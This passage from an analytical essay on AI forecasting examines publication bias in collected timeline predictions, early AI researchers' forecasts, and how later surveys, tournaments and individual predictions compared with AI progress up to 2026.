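The same survey shows how an enthusiastic group can dominate the combined results. Sixty-five per cent of the AGI attendees replied, compared with 29 per cent of the most-cited authors and 10 per cent of the Greek association. The AGI attendees made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and the overall median was 2040, the same as theirs. Walsh suspected that their large share made the median too early for AI researchers in general, and the later dates given by his own experts are consistent with that.

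### Which predictions reach the public

The collection could lean towards early dates even if every group were balanced, because people with short timelines have more reason to talk about them. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years may feel more need to warn society to prepare than someone who expects it in a century, and may find a publisher more easily. AI Impacts adds that people tend to state views they think others don't share, which favours both very long and very short predictions.

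AI Impacts gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, because it will be part of the world they describe, while the other five will have no reason to. Someone who collects the predictions from all ten books will find five, centred on about 2025. That is 25 years earlier than the centre of all ten writers' views, even though none of them lied or exaggerated.

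Collectors can add to this by recording only one side of a disagreement, as they did with Kurzweil's bet against Kapor. AI Impacts could correct that entry because Kapor had put his view in writing, but it cannot add the views of people who never stated them.

Both problems should affect surveys less. People usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and anonymous respondents can't become known for a bold view. Müller and Bostrom's response rates show that some self-selection remains, particularly as their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. But AI Impacts thought the difference was large enough to use surveys as a baseline for public statements.

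AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with statements from similar kinds of people. Two came from Kruel's interviews. The others came from William Bainbridge's 2005 survey, the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth in 2006, an informal 2007 survey by Bruce Klein, the 2009 AGI conference (AGI-09) and a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

| Survey | Median minPY in similar statements | Median in the survey | Difference in years |
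|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts gives different estimates of the gap on different pages. It puts the gap at "on the order of a decade" on its dataset page, but at less than a decade on its publication bias page and in its main review. On another page, it gives "roughly a decade" in the summary and up to two decades in the details. The table can support more than one of these estimates. The four numerical differences average almost ten years, but the average is under six if the three surveys within range count as zero.

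The individual rows are less certain than the choice between those figures. Kruel's interviews supply both the survey answers and some of the statements, so the first two rows partly compare people with themselves. The largest difference, +23, uses 2062 as the median for the "other" group, but AI Impacts elsewhere gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101. Using 2101 would put Bainbridge's respondents 16 years earlier than the statements.

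The AGI-09 row depends on which milestone counts as human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom report that the 21 respondents gave 2030 for passing a nine-year-old's school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The difference from the same statements could therefore be −3, +7 or +12 years, respectively.

Other problems make the gap look too small. At the AI@50 conference, only 23 of 123 people thought machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years. Fifty said it would take longer, and another fifty said it would never happen. The median answer was therefore some time after 2056, and AI Impacts appears to have used the earliest year that median could be. Public statements may also look less optimistic than the people who made them, because minPY dates can be later than those people really expected.

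It is reasonable to think that statements lean early, because the mechanism is plausible and most of the numbered differences are in that direction. "Less than a decade" is better read as a guess at the size of this lean than as a measurement.

### Were the early researchers so optimistic?

Comparing surveys with public statements helps in judging the field's early years, which produced most of the famous failed predictions. All six predictions from before 1980 in the edited MIRI dataset had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had predicted like everyone else, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one in 64. This would be weaker evidence if AI Impacts chose 1980 as the boundary after seeing the graph, but the six predictions still look unusually optimistic.

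A survey from the same era had different results. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll from the previous year that had asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near AI when a computer would show adult human intelligence. Of the 63 who answered that question, 17 said 20 years or less, 20 said 50 years and 26 said more than 50. The median was 50 years. AI Impacts compared it with the medians of ten surveys taken since 2005 and found it was the third furthest away of the eleven.

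The 17 short predictions had failed by 1992. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had still not been proved wrong. The 50-year predictions failed in 2022, when there was still no human-level AI, which brought the failures to 37 of 63, or 59 per cent. The other 26 people, 41 per cent, correctly said it would take more than 50 years.

The 59 per cent is hard to interpret because the poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so people who expected AI in 35 years and people who expected it in 55 might both have chosen 50. Little else is known about how the poll worked, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran it. Müller and Bostrom read the numbers in Michie's graph as percentages, with 17 per cent at 20 years, 19 per cent at 50 and 25 per cent beyond that. Their figures are probably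 counts, because they add up to only 62 per cent and are very close to the numbers of people who gave each answer.

Nearly three quarters of the group polled in 1972 expected AI to take more than twenty years, which does not fit the usual story that the whole field kept promising it within twenty. But the poll doesn't show that the founders of AI were cautious. By 1972 researchers had had sixteen years since the Dartmouth conference to find out how hard the problem was, and some of the public predictions were made well before the poll.

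Some of the quotations behind that story are also doubtful. The best known comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Darrach, the journalist listed in the original dataset's "expert" column. He quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying this and written a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, another researcher involved, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also made factual errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

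Minsky denied the forecast of three to eight years, but he was still an optimist. In 1967 he had himself written that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is much longer than three to eight years, but that forecast was still far too early.

Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate a 1960 prediction by Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face customer service. This context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests, because a comparative advantage means only that people would be relatively better at those jobs, which is possible even if machines can do all of them. Simon's claim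 about what machines could do is therefore still very bold, although he was moderate about who would be employed.

Other early predictions need no correction. In 1962, Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Sceptics left fewer dated predictions. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how soon human-level AI would come, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less motive to write about it. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that he was underrating computers. When Minsky offered bets on what the machines of the day would eventually do, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory,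 wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Neither Pierce nor Shannon named a year, so a collection of timeline predictions would leave them both out.

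## How later AI forecasts have compared with events

AI Impacts had almost no forecasts to score when it wrote its review. Forecasters have since made many forecasts about smaller events than the arrival of human-level AI, such as how well AI will do on a particular test by the end of a year. Many of these can now be checked, and they can prove too early or too late.

### Milestones in AI Impacts' surveys

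AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. It asked when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build an AI to do the task in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023 each respondent considered four of 39 tasks and gave three years for each, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent, so it need not match the middle respondent's answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that fitting the curves and averaging them both involve judgement.

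Some of the forecast dates were too late. In 2022, respondents expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. Fixing real software issues is harder, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* records that AI could resolve more than half of the real Python issues in one test by the end of 2024.

The largest known forecasting error is in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. Two months later, Alpöge proved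 the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, with Claude, though some might not count this as AI's own work because Alpöge guided part of it.

Other milestones took longer than researchers expected. In 2016 they thought AI would beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, but respondents in 2023 still put this in the future. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with the later rounds and found that the forecast dates for 15 had moved later. This result is hard to interpret because AI Impacts kept asking about every task, even those it might have considered done. Respondents who gave a future date for such a task may not have known about the achievement or may have read the task more strictly.

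The forecast for one of the most ambitious tasks, writing a *New York Times* bestseller, moved earlier instead. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to do this by 2049. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the dates from the next two rounds as about 2038 and about 2030.

Looking only at milestones that AI has reached makes the surveys seem more pessimistic than they were. A forecast is known to be too late as soon as AI reaches the milestone, but if AI hasn't reached it, the forecast can't be judged until its date passes. The MIRI dataset has the reverse problem, since its only identifiable errors are dates that were too early.

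### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Questions with a fixed closing date largely avoid this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have come due. Four of them concerned AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

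| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single unlikely outcome is weak evidence against a forecast, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the combination would have had about a 1 in 500 chance by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models drove all four, so they are better treated as one large surprise than as four separate ones.

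The olympiad question could also be resolved only because AI won gold, since it asked for the year in which this would happen. Without that question, the superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 12 per cent and the experts 30 per cent, which is still low.

The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of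 what models can do.

### Panels asked about 2025 and 2026

A group with much shorter timelines did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for that year in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI. Most heard of it through X or the site's newsletter. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with what happened:

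| Measure | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

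Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, since the real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

A broader group has underestimated AI more often. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so haste probably does not explain their errors. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected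 AI to score 14 per cent on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time the task takes human experts. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

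Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while experts underestimated it by less. He included his own forecasts, such as his expectation that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. The comparison supports a view Todd already held, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but most of the errors are easy to check against published scores.

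### Predictions by named individuals

By contrast, people who make bold public predictions have mostly expected too much. jessicata, a writer on LessWrong, collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. Of the 11 she graded for 2025, eight had expected more than happened. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. An X user predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Another predicted a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of knowledge, but the best score was 37.2 per cent.

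The list also includes a correct prediction by Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, that no single system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025. jessicata underestimated AI in her own prediction that it would still fail at some puzzle close to one she had set.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a similar record. Four of its five settled predictions had failed by September 2026. These included AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025, came true, although the superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance.

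Whether a prediction missed can depend on how the grader reads it. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. jessicata marked this as false "in the relevant sense" because she thought that counting lines of code was uninteresting. A commenter replied that lines were a natural measure of the amount of code and might be what Amodei meant, but still thought Amodei was probably wrong. Todd suggests it would have worked well to assume that whatever AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

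Predictions for 2026 have also been both too optimistic and too sceptical. David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of not reaching, by the end of 2026, AGI, which he defined as AI capable of doing all jobs. No such AI existed by early December. Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure", about a year later than he had predicted a year earlier. But Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. This turned out to be roughly right, although Marcus, according to Todd, had called it "pure fantasy".

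An outspoken individual came closer than a broad survey to predicting when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would do so in 2025. None did, but an AI solved one less than nine months after the end of that year. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave a date 28 years too late.

### Who speaks up

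Broad panels have therefore tended to predict AI achievements too late, and outspoken individuals too early. This is roughly what AI Impacts' account of publication bias implies, since people who expect dramatic progress soon have more reason to say so in public. The AI Digest survey adds some support, because its respondents also had short timelines but all answered the same questions, and their median forecasts were fairly accurate. Believing that AGI is near does not seem to be enough to make people overestimate the next year's progress.

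But some of the same pattern could come from how the collectors chose predictions. jessicata describes her list as a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. AI Forecast Ledger says it logs the "loudest" predictions, and such a list could contain many failures even if most public statements about AI were reasonable. Company leaders may also overstate progress because they have products to sell. Readers can't separate these causes using the lists, which are also too short to estimate the size of the bias in years.

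AI Impacts measured bias in public statements by comparing them with surveys, so the panels' errors also make that measurement less reliable. If survey respondents give dates that are too late, their error accounts for part of the gap between the two, and public statements are less biased than the comparison suggests.

### Whether AGI is still twenty years away

These results concern short-range forecasts, but surveys repeated over several years also provide a new test of the claim that forecasters always say AGI is about twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues still cite a persistent horizon of 15 to 25 years and leave open whether it has broken. AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in each round, and Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50 per cent chance:

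| Year asked | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for every task moved from 2061 to 2060 over six years, and then to 2047 a year later. The horizon shrank from 45 years to about 37 and then to 24, so researchers weren't just repeating the same number of years. A constant horizon would have moved the date to 2067 and then 2068.

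The most recent figures make it harder to rule out a habit of predicting AI about twenty years ahead. The 2023 forecast, at 24 years, was the first of the three to fall inside the 15-to-25-year window. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that beats very good professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, which is also 24 years away.

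The match is partly a coincidence, because the two surveys asked different people about different events. The 2050 date also leaves out the 20 per cent chance that panellists won't agree on AGI this century. Including it would move the date for a 50 per cent chance to the late 2050s. But the panel gave a later date than the 2023 respondents even though it was asked only about non-physical work, which should be easier to automate than every task. Experts as a whole do not agree that AGI will arrive within a few years.

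Some specialist forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did before. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless society deliberately slows development substantially. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

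These forecasters' dates haven't stayed a fixed number of years away, nor have they moved steadily in one direction. In April 2025, *AI 2027* gave 2028 as a rough median for an AI that could do all the coding the best engineers do. Later that year Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, ran a model with his median settings and got May 2031 for automated coding and March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher. His colleagues' latest forecast for a comparable researcher is several years earlier than his.

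The recent changes bring many forecasts close to 2033, the median prediction of the AGI researchers in the MIRI dataset, whom AI Impacts considered the most biased group. If human-level AI arrives around then, those researchers will have been more accurate than other AI researchers. But 2033 hasn't come yet, and agreement between old and new forecasts doesn't show that either is right.

### From test scores to AGI

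If experts underestimate progress on benchmarks, that is some reason to think their AGI dates are also too late, provided they derive those dates from expected benchmark progress. It is a weaker reason if they think benchmarks leave out much of what workers do. For example, Epoch AI points out that the machine learning problems in RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

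The AI Digest data give little support for the correction. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risks by 2100, though that is a different subject from the date of AGI.

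Economic effects also don't necessarily follow test scores closely. AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, but Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### How wording changes the date

Survey dates also depend heavily on the question. In 2023 researchers gave 2047 for machines surpassing people at every task and 2116 for machines surpassing them in every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Only the question about tasks told them to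 assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Forecasts for the same event also vary with how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability that AI would arrive within each. For machines that surpass people at every task, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed periods. Fixed periods had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

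That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts used both versions in both years. Even the more conservative version gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from the two versions combined in 2022. Repeated surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of any particular date.
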